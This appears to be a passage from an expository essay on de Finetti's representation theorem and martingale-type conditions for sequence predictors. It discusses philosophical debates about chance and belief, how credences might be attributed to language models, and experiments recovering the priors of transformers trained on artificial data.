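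Battiston and Cappello define almost conditionally identically distributed (almost c.i.d.) sequences, in which, after n items, the probabilities of any event for the next item and for the one after it may differ by at most ξₙ. If the expected total of the ξₙ is finite, the forecasts converge with probability one and the sequence is asymptotically exchangeable. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables*, require only that the total be finite with probability one. Aswadi and colleagues call the condition "asymptotically c.i.d." and say only that the bound vanishes, which does not guarantee convergence if the total is infinite.

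One example is the plug-in forecaster, who estimates a parameter and then treats the estimate as exact. Suppose the forecast for the next number is a normal distribution centred on the average of the n numbers so far, with a fixed variance. The next number will shift the average a little, so the variance for the number after next is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/(n + 1)². The martingale property fails, but the drift falls off like 1/n², so its total is finite. The forecaster therefore has a distribution over the eventual value of the mean, despite never specifying a prior over it. Drift introduces bias, since the present forecast need not equal the average of the limiting forecast. Battiston and Cappello show that forecasts for items further and further ahead do approach that average.

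Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, use a quasi-martingale condition, which requires the expected absolute drift to have a finite total for each event. An almost c.i.d. sequence with a finite expected total satisfies it, because one bound then covers every event. They study forecasts of a bounded output from an input, where the forecasts vary continuously with the input. Under the condition, the forecasts converge at every input. If each input is also independent of earlier outputs given the earlier inputs, later outputs become independent in the limit. To justify a normal approximation centred on the present forecast, the total must stay finite even when the drift at step n is multiplied by √n. The posterior's width shrinks like 1/√n, so the remaining drift must shrink faster for the centre to be right.

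A later version of the same article replaces this with a signed condition, under which upward and downward drifts may cancel. It requires only that the sum of all future drifts shrink to zero with probability one. The forecasts then converge as before, and analogous conditions on how fast this sum shrinks give the normal approximation. Drift can satisfy the signed condition but violate the quasi-martingale condition only if it keeps changing direction. If the drift is always upward, its expected total cannot exceed one, because a probability cannot rise above one.

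The table applies these conditions to some simple predictors of coin tosses. With only two outcomes, a predictor satisfies both the almost c.i.d. and the quasi-martingale condition if the expected total of its absolute drift is finite.

| Forecast for heads after n tosses | Zero drift | Finite total of absolute drift | Signed condition | Forecasts converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-step rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
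| 1/2 + 1/(4n) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2 + 1/(4n) if n is even, 1/2 − 1/(4n) if n is odd | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1/2 + 1/(8√n) after heads, 1/2 − 1/(8√n) after tails | No | No | No | Yes |
| 1/2 + sin(log n)/4 | No | No | No | No |

The last predictor's drift tends to zero, since its forecast changes by at most about 1/(4n) per toss, yet the forecast swings between 1/4 and 3/4 forever. The predictor that slightly favours a repetition of the last toss shows that a predictor can fail all of these conditions, even the signed one, and still have a limit. Its forecasts converge to 1/2, but its drifts add up like a random walk whose steps shrink too slowly for the sum to converge.

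### Limits that finite data may never reach

Convergent forecasts always make a sequence asymptotically exchangeable, and Leisen, Pratelli and Rigo (2025), in *Weak convergence of predictive distributions*, show that convergence in probability is enough. But a sequence can be asymptotically exchangeable without having convergent forecasts. *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (2026) describes one in which each item is a hidden level plus fresh noise. The level at step n is the sum of n independent normal variables with mean zero, divided by √n. Over any short stretch late in the sequence, the level hardly moves, so the items look like draws around a fixed unknown mean. But the levels at steps 100 and 400 have a correlation of only 1/2, and so do the levels at steps 10,000 and 40,000. The forecasts therefore never converge, and there is no permanent mean for a predictor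 to have beliefs about.

A fixed memory creates a different obstacle. For example, a windowed version of Laplace's rule uses only the last two tosses. After two heads its forecast is 3/4, but the average of its next forecast is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 11/16, a drift of −1/16. The same drift recurs every time two heads appear, so its total is infinite. The forecasts cannot converge either, because every window keeps recurring. For a model with a limited context, measuring drift within the context can show how closely the model behaves like a martingale over that length, but it cannot establish a limit for a sequence that continues beyond the context.

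### Drift in Markov exchangeable sequences

All these conditions concern forecasts that approach a single distribution, which is the wrong requirement when order matters. The doubled version of Laplace's rule, which keeps separate counts for tosses that follow heads and tosses that follow tails, has an exact prior over transition matrices. After the twenty alternating tosses that end in tails, it gives heads probability 10/11 on the next toss and 10/11 × 1/12 + 1/11 × 10/12, or about 0.15, on the toss after that. The drift is large even though the predictor updates its prior exactly by Bayes' rule.

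Aswadi and colleagues report that no comparable series of weaker conditions is known for Markov exchangeability. Fortini and Petrone describe a partially c.i.d. condition, which makes several parallel sequences, such as the tosses of several coins, partially exchangeable in the limit. This condition does not cover a single sequence with transitions. A Markov version would have to track the forecasts made after each item separately, because those forecasts converge to the rows of the transition matrix. Until such conditions are known, a predictor that fails a martingale test may have no latent parameter, or it may have one that the test was not designed to find.

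## What the theorems license us to say about beliefs

People who accept the mathematics still disagree about how to interpret the prior. The dispute was originally about whether a human forecaster whose opinions about a series of coin tosses are exchangeable also has an opinion about an unknown chance of heads.

### De Finetti's denial of chance

According to Poirier, de Finetti's slogan "Probability does not exist" meant that a probability reflects a person's beliefs about reality and is not a property of reality itself. An observer can still measure a person's probability. Suppose that a forecaster announces a probability q for heads and receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. If the forecaster's real probability is p, announcing q = p minimizes the expected penalty. No such scheme works for beliefs about an unknown chance of heads, because the penalty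 would depend on that chance, which no finite number of tosses can settle.

On the strict version of this view, as Schwarz sets it out, credences, or degrees of belief, concern only events that occur, such as a toss landing heads. A "credence about the chance of heads" is shorthand for the mixing measure μ, which summarizes credences about tosses. A strict follower of de Finetti would not say that a coin has an unknown chance of heads, or that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds. Schwarz calls this an error theory, a view that treats a whole area of ordinary and scientific talk as mistaken. Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms wrote that "nothing is lost" by giving up objective chance. Schwarz considers this an exaggeration if they meant the strict view.

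The main argument for de Finetti's approach is that it explains why we can learn about chances from outcomes. Schwarz asks us to imagine that chances are basic physical quantities, and that a creator sets the chance of heads with a dial and then separately decides how each toss lands. Every sequence of outcomes is compatible with every setting except 0 and 1, so it is a mystery why equal numbers of heads and tails should make anyone confident that the dial is near 1/2. Bayes' rule gives this result only if we assume that credence in heads, given that its chance is θ, should equal θ. If talk of chance merely summarises exchangeable credences about tosses, that assumption is part of the summary and needs no further defence. Identifying chance with the actual frequency of heads does not solve the problem, because a fair coin could then never be tossed an odd number of times.

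### The prior as a belief about chance

The philosopher Skyrms agreed that opinions about outcomes come first but drew a milder conclusion, which he called a pragmatic reduction. On this view, μ is the person's belief about chance. Skyrms reduces having an opinion about chance to having opinions about outcomes, but he does not define the word "chance" in terms of outcomes. If someone's forecasts follow Laplace's rule, that pattern makes it true that they give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that heads has a chance above 1/2.

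People also hold opinions that combine chances with outcomes. They may think that a coin favours heads and that at least one of its first three tosses will land heads. Since μ covers only hypotheses about chance, it gives this combination no probability. Schwarz therefore defines an extended credence Cr* over pairs of an outcome sequence and a chance. For n tosses with h heads and any set A of possible chances,

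Cr*(x₁, …, xₙ and θ in A) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ μ(dθ)

where the integral runs over A only. Under Laplace's rule, the combined opinion has probability 31/64, which is the integral of 1 − (1 − θ)³ from 1/2 to 1. The extension involves no new choices, because the forecasts determine μ and μ determines Cr*.

With this extension, "the coin favours heads" is true or false relative to a pair of outcomes and chances, so people can use it in ordinary reasoning. A person who asserts it conveys that they have more credence in heads than in tails and that seeing a few tosses would not change this. The chances also do not depend on anyone's opinion. Someone with a sensible extended credence will reject the claim that radium would decay more slowly if physicists changed their minds about it.

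Schwarz concedes that the account still seems somewhat subjective. Two scientists with different enough symmetries in their credences could look at the same data, and one could conclude that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds while the other concludes that it is 42 years. Schwarz's optional remedy is to suppose that there is an objectively correct prior and that people's beliefs about chance ought to match its extension. Schwarz allows that, on this version, a confused person's beliefs about chance may have no connection with their beliefs about outcomes. The person's forecasts then show what they ought to believe about chance, but we may not be able to infer from them what the person does believe.

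### Two numbers in the brain

Schwarz also conjectures that the brain stores opinions in something like the form of de Finetti's representation, which would make that representation "cognitively real". Fifty tosses can come out in 2⁵⁰ ways, about 1.1 quadrillion, and no brain could store a separate probability for each and revise them all after every toss. A beta distribution over θ takes only two numbers, and each toss adds 1 to one of them. If the conjecture is right, people believe in chances because of how they store their expectations.

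This is an internal attribution, and its only support is economy of memory. Economy favours compact rules, but many of these are not exchangeable. For example, the half-step rule stores only its current forecast, and the windowed version of Laplace's rule stores only the last few tosses. Even if we grant exchangeability, economy doesn't show that the stored numbers describe a chance. After h heads and t tails, a beta distribution that began as uniform has parameters h + 1 and t + 1, which is almost the same pair that a machine would store if it merely counted heads and tails.

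### Reasoning as if there were chances

Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025), in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, defend an as-if reading in the spirit of Skyrms. On their account, a doctor who says that a treatment has a 60 per cent chance of success is expressing exchangeable opinions about patients. After many reports of outcomes, the corresponding distribution over θ has narrowed around 0.6. The doctor need not suppose that the treatment has a success rate as a hidden property.

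Readers of the post objected that explaining chance as something in the mind does not show that there is none in the world, and that quantum mechanics may well include real chances. The three authors agreed, replying that the theorem does not rule out real chances and shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning does not require them.

They also speculate briefly that a transformer trained to predict observable events might use latent variables to do so, and might treat some of them as real things, as people have done with chances. De Finetti's theorem gives this idea only limited support, since a system with two counters can make the same forecasts as one with a latent parameter.

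### Being representable and having beliefs

De Finetti, Skyrms and Schwarz all begin with a person who has credences about outcomes, and ask what follows about chance. But it is unclear whether a machine's forecasts are credences. The theorem cannot settle this, because it applies to any exchangeable probabilities. For example, we can treat Pólya's urn as a predictor of its own draws and use the theorem to derive a uniform prior for it, even though an urn has no beliefs.

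Decision theorists have argued over a similar step. Their representation theorems show that if a person's preferences among options satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, there are probabilities and utilities for which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The disputed step is to identify these probabilities and utilities with the person's actual degrees of belief and desires. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume the expected utility framework.

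We can describe the same choices differently by replacing every probability p with a degree of belief p² and having the person take square roots before averaging utilities. The degrees of belief in heads and tails for a fair coin are then 1/4 each, so they don't sum to one. Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when such alternatives describe a different psychology and when they merely change the notation. The squared version looks like a change of notation, because every step in one description translates into a step in the other.

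The uniqueness of the mixing measure partly answers Zynda's objection. A sequence predictor's outputs are already probabilities, so there are no unknown utilities to adjust against them, and only one μ fits if we require the tosses to be independent given θ. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky showed that without such a requirement, every process has infinitely many Bayesian representations. Saying only that a predictor behaves as if it had some prior over some hypotheses therefore doesn't constrain its forecasts, whereas saying that it behaves as if it had a uniform prior over a coin's bias fixes every one of them.

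Meacham and Weisberg (2011) object in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that being able to represent something as having certain beliefs does not show that it has them. Uniqueness does not answer this objection, because the theorems they criticise already give a unique probability function. They remark that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Because his preferences are the same, the theorems still assign Holmes his old beliefs, which he no longer has.

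Excluding such cases requires a further assumption connecting preferences with beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if this assumption is empirical, it is unjustified. People often act against their better judgement. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. If the assumption is not empirical, they argue, the resulting account of belief is uninteresting.

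Holmes has a counterpart among sequence predictors. A machine could contain both a pair of counters and a grid of weights over θ, but calculate its forecasts from the counters alone. If an engineer overwrites the grid so that all the weight is on θ = 0.9, the forecasts do not change, so the theorem still gives a uniform prior, even though the only distribution over θ in the machine is now far from uniform. The uniqueness result identifies the prior that the forecasts match, but leaves open whether the machine has that prior in any further sense.

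The dilemma does less damage to as-if attributions. They are true by definition whenever the forecasts match, but they are still informative, because an investigator who has established one can work out the machine's forecast after a thousand tosses from the number of heads. Meacham and Weisberg's criticism applies to someone who also asserts, without further evidence, that the machine computes its forecasts from a prior. Meacham and Weisberg mention an alternative approach in Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's 2007 article, which takes degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition in terms of preferences. On such a view, a system might even have beliefs about θ that its forecasts don't reflect.

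### A lookup table

A lookup table that stores a forecast for every history of up to 49 tosses has 2⁵⁰ − 1 entries. If every entry agrees with Laplace's rule, the table assigns each sequence of fifty tosses the same probability that a program applying the rule with two counters would assign it. Every as-if attribution that is true of one over those fifty tosses is therefore true of the other.

The program and the table have little in common internally. Changing the program's formula to (h + 2)/(n + 4) produces another exchangeable predictor, whose prior favours biases near 1/2. Making the same change to the table means rewriting most of its entries, and rewriting only the entry for HT would destroy exchangeability, because it would no longer agree with the entry for TH. The program's forecasts are consistent with one another because a single formula generates them, while the table's are consistent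 only because somebody filled it in that way.

A defender of the as-if reading can accept all this. If attributions of belief only describe outputs, the same attributions apply to any machines with the same outputs, including the lookup table. Anyone who objects to attributing beliefs to the table on these grounds is thinking of belief as something internal to the machine.

Another reply is that such tables quickly become too large to build as the sequences get longer. For 300 tosses, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that matches Laplace's rule on all sequences of that length must therefore compute its forecasts from the history. This inference from outputs to mechanism is sound, and it is the best part of Schwarz's storage argument. But it doesn't show whether the computation involves a distribution over θ.

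Schwarz's extended credence assigns probabilities to statements about θ itself, which suggests a way to distinguish an opinion about θ from a tally of tosses. Suppose we learn before the first toss that θ, the coin's bias toward heads, is at least 1/2. If a machine forecasts from a grid of weighted values of θ, we can enter this information by deleting the weights on values below 1/2 and rescaling the rest. Its forecast for heads becomes 3/4. After three tails the forecast drops only to 3/5, and it never goes below 1/2 however many tails follow.

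The program with two counters has no way to represent this information. We could set its counters as if two heads had already occurred, which also gives a forecast of 3/4, but after three tails the forecast would be 3/7. The two machines give the same forecasts after every sequence of tosses but differ in how they can use other evidence about the coin. De Finetti's theorem applies only to histories made up of tosses, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

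### Frequencies and bent coins

After ten heads in ten tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads the probability 11/12. In the theorem, θ is the long-run frequency of heads, and a high frequency could have many causes. The coin might be bent, the person tossing it might be skilled, or early accidents might have set the frequency, as they do in Pólya's urn. If the opinions about θ are the same in each case, so are the probabilities of all sequences of tosses. Forecasts for a single series therefore give an observer no reason to say that the predictor believes in one of these causes, such as a bent coin, rather than another.

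We can tell some of them apart by looking at a wider range of forecasts. Suppose the same person switches to a new coin. A predictor that attributes the ten heads to the old coin should return to a probability of 1/2 for heads, whereas one that attributes them to the thrower should stay at 11/12.

Schwarz's account allows for such beliefs, since in a realistic version the "outcomes" make up the entire history of the world. The shape of a coin is then another fact a person has credences about, and a belief that the coin is bent appears as a correlation between its shape and how it lands. A predictor that receives and produces only the symbols H and T makes no forecasts about shapes or throwers, so nothing in its outputs could count as a belief that the coin is bent.

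Poirier, following de Finetti, treats parameters as convenient labels for probability distributions and "lubricants" for thought and communication. Whether they exist in the real world is, for Poirier, a question "only of metaphysical importance". This view may satisfy a statistician who will only forecast more tosses of the same kind, but it is less satisfactory for someone who needs to know how a predictor will respond when the coin changes.

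### Forecasts about text

A language model's forecasts concern the next token. If a prompt lists the results of some coin tosses, the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" as the next word are probabilities for how such a text continues. People who make up lists of tosses tend to avoid long runs, so if the training text contains many invented lists, a good text predictor may favour "tails" after four heads in a row. This is a reasonable forecast about the text, but it would be a mistake to read it as an opinion about coins. Even if the model's forecasts were exchangeable, θ would be the long-run frequency of the word "heads" in the text.

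Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who ascribe degrees of confidence to language models usually mean it literally. They think it is plausible that the models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Output probabilities apply to tokens rather than to the propositions that credences are about, so inferring credences from them requires what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle.

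Their example is the question of whether David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. The simplest principle equates the model's credence with the probability of the token "Yes". It fails because "sure" and "absolutely" would also affirm the proposition. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens also fails, because models give some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for affirming and denying do not sum to one. Dividing each total by their sum solves that problem but ignores words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" and a 12 per cent probability of "probably" into a single credence. Models also give different probabilities when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

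Prompts that list coin tosses avoid the trouble with "probably", because the model only has to continue a list. But an investigator who compares only "heads" and "tails" still has to discard the other tokens and rescale the two probabilities. The wording also still matters, because a list of "H" and "T" might yield different forecasts from a list of whole words, and so imply a different prior or none.

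Another complication is that an as-if attribution applies to a model only at a particular temperature. Temperature is a text-generation setting that makes a model's probabilities more extreme when it is low and more even when it is high. Keeling and Street suggest that if any temperature is a guide to a model's credences, it is the one used in training, typically 1. Temperature also affects exchangeability. Lowering it from 1 to 1/2 squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them. If we do this to Laplace's rule, HHT has probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 1/25, and HTH has 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/20. The probability now depends on the order of the tosses, so no prior over θ fits.

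Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth about some things as a by-product. Similarly, a language model might track facts about the world as a means of predicting text.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt, however, that behaviour alone can reveal whether a model does this. We can elicit a person's credences with bets or scoring rules, but a language model cannot receive the money and may have no preferences, which makes the representation theorems of decision theory hard to apply. De Finetti's theorem is easier to apply because it needs only probabilities, which a model supplies for any history that fits into its context. But these are probabilities of tokens, and the theorem does not connect them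 to the world.

They propose to look for beliefs inside the model, for example with a probe, which is a separate model trained to read some property from a network's internal state. They list four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads is mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it obeys the laws of logic or probability, and rephrasing a sentence does not change it.
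- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein devised their standards for representations of truth, but the standards carry over to θ without much change. The distribution read from the network should concentrate near the actual bias as tosses accumulate, and its probabilities should sum to one. A single method should recover it from prompts of different lengths and wordings, and altering it should change the forecasts as a change of opinion would. Accuracy alone is too weak a standard. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the score of a probe chosen for accuracy fell from over 80 per cent on common facts to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences. With coins, a probe might estimate the bias accurately from any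 network that keeps a record of the tosses, even if the network doesn't use that record to form an opinion about θ.

### Sensible predictors without the symmetry

Schwarz argues that reasonable forecasters are not always exchangeable, so a failure of exchangeability need not mean that something is wrong. One example is a prior that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Roughly, it makes a sequence more probable the shorter the programs that generate it, so simple patterns get much more weight than random-looking sequences. Two sequences of the same length almost never have the same probability under it. Schwarz considers it an attractive candidate for an objective prior, even though no computer can calculate it. A forecaster who used it would have no prior over a coin's bias in de Finetti's sense.

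Making a predictor even slightly more like Solomonoff's is enough to destroy exchangeability. Suppose a predictor gives probability 0.01 to perfect alternation, starting with heads, and 0.99 to Laplace's rule. The twenty alternating tosses HTHT…HT then have a probability of just over 0.01. Any other sequence with ten heads and ten tails has probability 0.99/3,879,876, which is about 39,000 times smaller. After the alternating tosses, the predictor gives heads a probability of almost 1 on the next toss, compared with 1/2 after any of the other sequences.

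Of the 184,756 sequences with ten heads and ten tails, only one has a different probability from the rest. An investigator who compared randomly chosen reorderings would almost certainly miss it and judge the predictor exchangeable. This judgement would be correct for most purposes, because once the tosses break the pattern, the forecasts are exactly those of Laplace's rule. The predictor has a prior over θ conditional on the pattern failing, which is the kind of repair Schwarz suggested for human opinion.

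The predictor's lack of symmetry is not evidence that it lacks beliefs. It updates by Bayes' rule throughout, with one more hypothesis than Laplace had. A commenter on Schwarz's blog post said that Solomonoff's prior is also supposed to be equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over all possible sequences. That mixture gives a Bayesian description of the prior, but its hypotheses are entire sequences rather than possible biases of a coin.

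Schwarz responds that computationally limited agents need symmetries even if ideal ones do not. If so, a predictor with more computing power may depart further from exchangeability, because it can recognise more patterns.

### What each attribution requires

The table lists five claims from weakest to strongest, and each requires everything in the rows above it. The first two are as-if attributions, and the third and fourth together make up the internal attribution. By this standard, the program with two counters has a posterior over θ. Its counts are the same after any two histories that lead to the same posterior, a single formula recovers the posterior from the counts, and changing the counts changes the forecasts accordingly. The only claim that fails for this program is that it has a belief about the coin. For a language model, each claim must also specify the temperature and the form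 of the prompt.

| Claim about the predictor | Further requirement | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Its forecasts over n items match some prior over θ | Symmetry at every history of up to n items, including patterned ones, and an exchangeable extension to an infinite sequence | The predictor that gives 0.01 to perfect alternation |
| They match one particular prior | A recoverable θ, which takes histories long enough to rule out other priors | Any predictor that we have observed for only three tosses |
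| It encodes a distribution over θ | An internal state that depends on the history only through the posterior, and from which a single method recovers the posterior | The lookup table, which needs the whole history to find its entry |
| It uses that distribution | Forecasts that change when we alter the internal state, as they would after the same change in the posterior | The machine that has a grid but forecasts from its counters |
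| It has a belief about the coin | Appropriate responses to other information about the coin, such as a lower limit on its bias or news that someone has replaced it | The program with two counters |

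## Transformers trained on data with a known prior

Nobody knows which prior a perfect predictor of human text would have. Researchers therefore compare a network's forecasts with those of an ideal Bayesian by training small transformers on artificial data generated from a prior they choose. For each training sequence, they draw a hidden task θ, such as a coin's bias, from the prior and then generate items from that task. Aswadi and colleagues call a transformer trained this way a Bayes-filtered transformer.

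### Why the training loss leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose that every training sequence comes from a new coin whose bias follows the uniform prior. The network receives only the tosses. Its loss on each toss, the log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The product of the forecasts is the probability q(x) that the network's induced joint distribution gives to the whole sequence x, so the total loss on x is −log q(x). If P is the joint distribution of the training sequences, the average loss is

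−Σ P(x) log q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log(P(x)/q(x))

where the sums run over all sequences of the training length. The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the relative entropy between P and q, which is zero when q equals P and positive otherwise. The average loss is therefore lowest when the network's joint distribution is P. Its forecasts are then the posterior predictive distributions for the prior that generated the data. With a uniform prior over the bias, the optimum is Laplace's rule. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, used this argument to explain why networks trained on many related tasks behave as if they had a probabilistic model of those tasks.

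The loss does not include the hidden bias. The prior affects training only through the proportions of different sequences in the data. Among three million training sequences, about one million begin with two heads, and about 750,000 of those continue with a third. This share is 3/4, although the average bias of all the coins is 1/2, because coins that favour heads are more likely to start with two heads. A network that learns how often each history continues with heads will therefore forecast 3/4 after HH, as Laplace's rule does. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered" because they describe it as already filtered by Bayes' rule.

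The 2025 article *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* states that this result requires a network expressive enough to represent the ideal predictor and training that converges fully. The argument also requires unlimited data. Real training falls short of all three conditions. If the average loss exceeds the minimum by 0.001 per toss, the relative entropy over 511 tosses is about 0.5, and Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of an event to be wrong by as much as 0.5. An excess of one millionth per toss would reduce the possible error to 0.016.

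The loss also weights each history by how often it occurs in training. Bad forecasts after very rare histories barely increase the loss, and forecasts after impossible histories are not constrained by it. Ortega and colleagues add that accuracy on sequences longer than those used in training depends on how well the network generalises.

A different loss can have a less informative optimum. Many regression experiments train the network to output a single number and penalise its squared error. The best output is then the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, so the network isn't trained to represent the rest of the distribution. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error into the posterior variance, which no predictor can avoid, and the Bayes gap, which is the average squared difference between the network's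 prediction and the posterior mean. They prove an upper limit on the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer and bounded data. This limit falls as the network gets more features and sees more and longer training sequences, provided the number of features grows slowly enough relative to the data.

In practice, trained networks often come close to the Bayes-optimal ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that trained networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents on several prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among gambles with unknown payoffs.

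### Predictive Monte Carlo

A trained network only approximates the optimal predictor for its training data, so its forecasts may match a different prior or none. Predictive Monte Carlo, which Fortini and Petrone introduced in 2020, is a way to find out which prior they match, if any. It uses the same simulation as the martingale posterior. The network extends a prompt into a long sequence by sampling from its own forecasts, and the researcher computes θ from the completed sequence (for a coin, the proportion of heads). Repeating this many times from the same prompt gives an approximate posterior over θ, while starting from an empty prompt gives an approximate prior.

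Aswadi and colleagues first tried this on a two-layer transformer trained on coin tosses with a uniform prior on the coin's bias. One prompt had 32 tosses, 5 heads and 27 tails. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), these counts give the posterior Beta(6, 28), which has a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. They generated 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each and recorded the proportion of heads in each full sequence of 482. These proportions closely followed Beta(6, 28), and those from an empty prompt closely followed the uniform prior. They made the same comparison for nine prompts, generated with biases from 0.1 to 0.9.

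Stopping after 450 tosses introduces only a small error here. If the network followed Laplace's rule exactly, the recorded proportions would have a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of 0.064. The completed sequences also fit within the 511 tosses the network was trained on, so the method does not rely on how the network behaves at unfamiliar lengths.

Like any test of outputs alone, this supports only the claim that the network behaves as if it had beliefs, since a network that just counted heads and tails could produce the same samples.

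### Three families of tasks

In their main experiments, Aswadi and colleagues used three kinds of data that other researchers had studied separately. Two are exchangeable, and the third is Markov exchangeable.

| | Balls from an urn | Linear regression | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden task θ | Proportions of 12 colours | 8 weights | Transition matrix for 10 states |
| Broad prior | Uniform over all proportions | Independent standard normal weights | Uniform over each row of the matrix |
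| Number of training tasks | 1 to 4,096 | 1 to 65,536 | 4 to 2,048 |
| Prompt | 16 draws | 8 input–output pairs | 8 states |
| Continuation | 239 draws | 56 pairs | 400 states |
| Estimate of θ | Frequency of each colour | Least-squares fit | Smoothed transition frequencies |
| Network parameters | 118,000 | 3.5 million | 100,000 |

Each network trained on a finite list of tasks. The researchers drew M tasks from the broad prior once, then generated each training sequence from one of them, chosen at random. The ideal predictor for this data has a prior that gives each of the M tasks probability 1/M. They compared each network with this predictor and with one that has the broad prior. They call the first predictor "memorizing" and the second "generalizing", because only the second can learn a task that is not on the list.

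Earlier regression experiments had trained networks to output a single number, but predictive Monte Carlo needs a distribution to sample from. Aswadi and colleagues therefore divided the range from −10 to 10 into 256 intervals and trained the network to assign a probability to each. During the simulated continuations, they drew each new input from a standard normal distribution and used the network only for the output.

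They compared each network with the two references on both its predictions and the recovered distribution over θ. For predictions, they used the mean squared difference between the network's average prediction and the reference's in regression, and a symmetrised relative entropy for urns and Markov chains. For distributions over θ, they used the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between a draw from one distribution and a draw from the other, minus the average distance between two draws from the first distribution and the same average for the second. As a check, they also used the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both distributions onto random directions, compares them along each line and averages the results.

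The comparison over θ can distinguish predictors that make the same forecast. A predictor whose prior puts all its weight on a bias of 1/2 and one whose prior splits its weight equally between 1/4 and 3/4 give the same forecast on the first toss, but the energy distance between their priors is 2 × 1/4 − 0 − 1/4 = 1/4. Aswadi and colleagues give a regression example in which two priors lead to posteriors with the same mean. For one new input, the forecast of the output has one peak under one prior and two under the other, but its mean is the same under both.

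Such examples show a weakness of comparing average predictions or forecasts after a few short prompts. The weakness does not extend to predictions in general, because an exchangeable predictor's full set of forecasts determines its prior. Predictive Monte Carlo has the advantage that its long continuations use forecasts after many more histories.

With few training tasks, the method recovered the finite prior in all three families. The regression network trained on eight tasks produced weights concentrated near those eight rather than spread over the normal distribution they were drawn from. When a prompt came from one of its training tasks, the recovered posterior also closely matched the posterior from the finite prior. The urn network trained on eight tasks and the Markov network trained on four gave similar results, and their posteriors matched closely even when prompts came from new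 tasks.

The match was looser for Markov chains. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that this is because a small network has to keep track of all 90 free parameters in a ten-state transition matrix. They also mention that their reference posteriors ignore the information in the first state. Their way of estimating θ probably contributes too, because its smoothing adds one to every transition count. In 400 steps, a chain visits each of ten states 40 times on average, so a transition with probability 0.5 would appear as about 21/50 = 0.42, even if the network were perfect.

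### Regression prompts from new tasks

When the regression network trained on eight tasks received a prompt from a new task, the method recovered a posterior that matched neither the finite-prior posterior nor the broad-prior posterior. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations and say that they do not know which is correct.

One is that the network really does depart from both references on unfamiliar prompts. The training loss makes this plausible. Each output has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the outputs of two randomly chosen tasks typically differ by several units. Eight pairs from a new task are therefore extremely improbable under all eight training tasks, so the network has had almost no training on such histories. The unfamiliar urn prompts may have caused no mismatch because sixteen balls from an urn with new proportions could easily have come from one of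 the training urns.

The other explanation is that the samples are not draws from a posterior. Predictive Monte Carlo is valid if the network's joint distribution is exchangeable, or becomes so in the limit. Aswadi and colleagues did not test this condition for any of their networks. They treat agreement between the recovered distribution and a known reference as sufficient support for the method, so they have no such support when the distribution agrees with neither reference. Weights fitted to the network's continuations would still have some distribution, but it might not represent a belief about a fixed set of weights.

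The fitting procedure could also produce a mismatch by itself, because least squares fits the prompt and the continuation together. Suppose the network continued the prompt exactly as the finite prior requires, by following one of its eight training tasks. Eight of the 64 pairs would then come from the new task and 56 from the training task, so the fitted weights would lie about an eighth of the way from the training task to the new one and match neither reference. Fitting only the continuation would remove this error, leaving the two explanations of Aswadi and colleagues for any remaining mismatch.

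### When a network departs from its training prior

A network trained on a finite list of tasks minimises its loss by acting on the finite prior. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that transformers do not do this when the list contains enough tasks. Their regression problems also had eight weights, and each sequence contained up to sixteen pairs. The predictor with the finite prior averages the listed weight vectors, favouring those that better fit the prompt. The predictor with the broad normal prior is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights.

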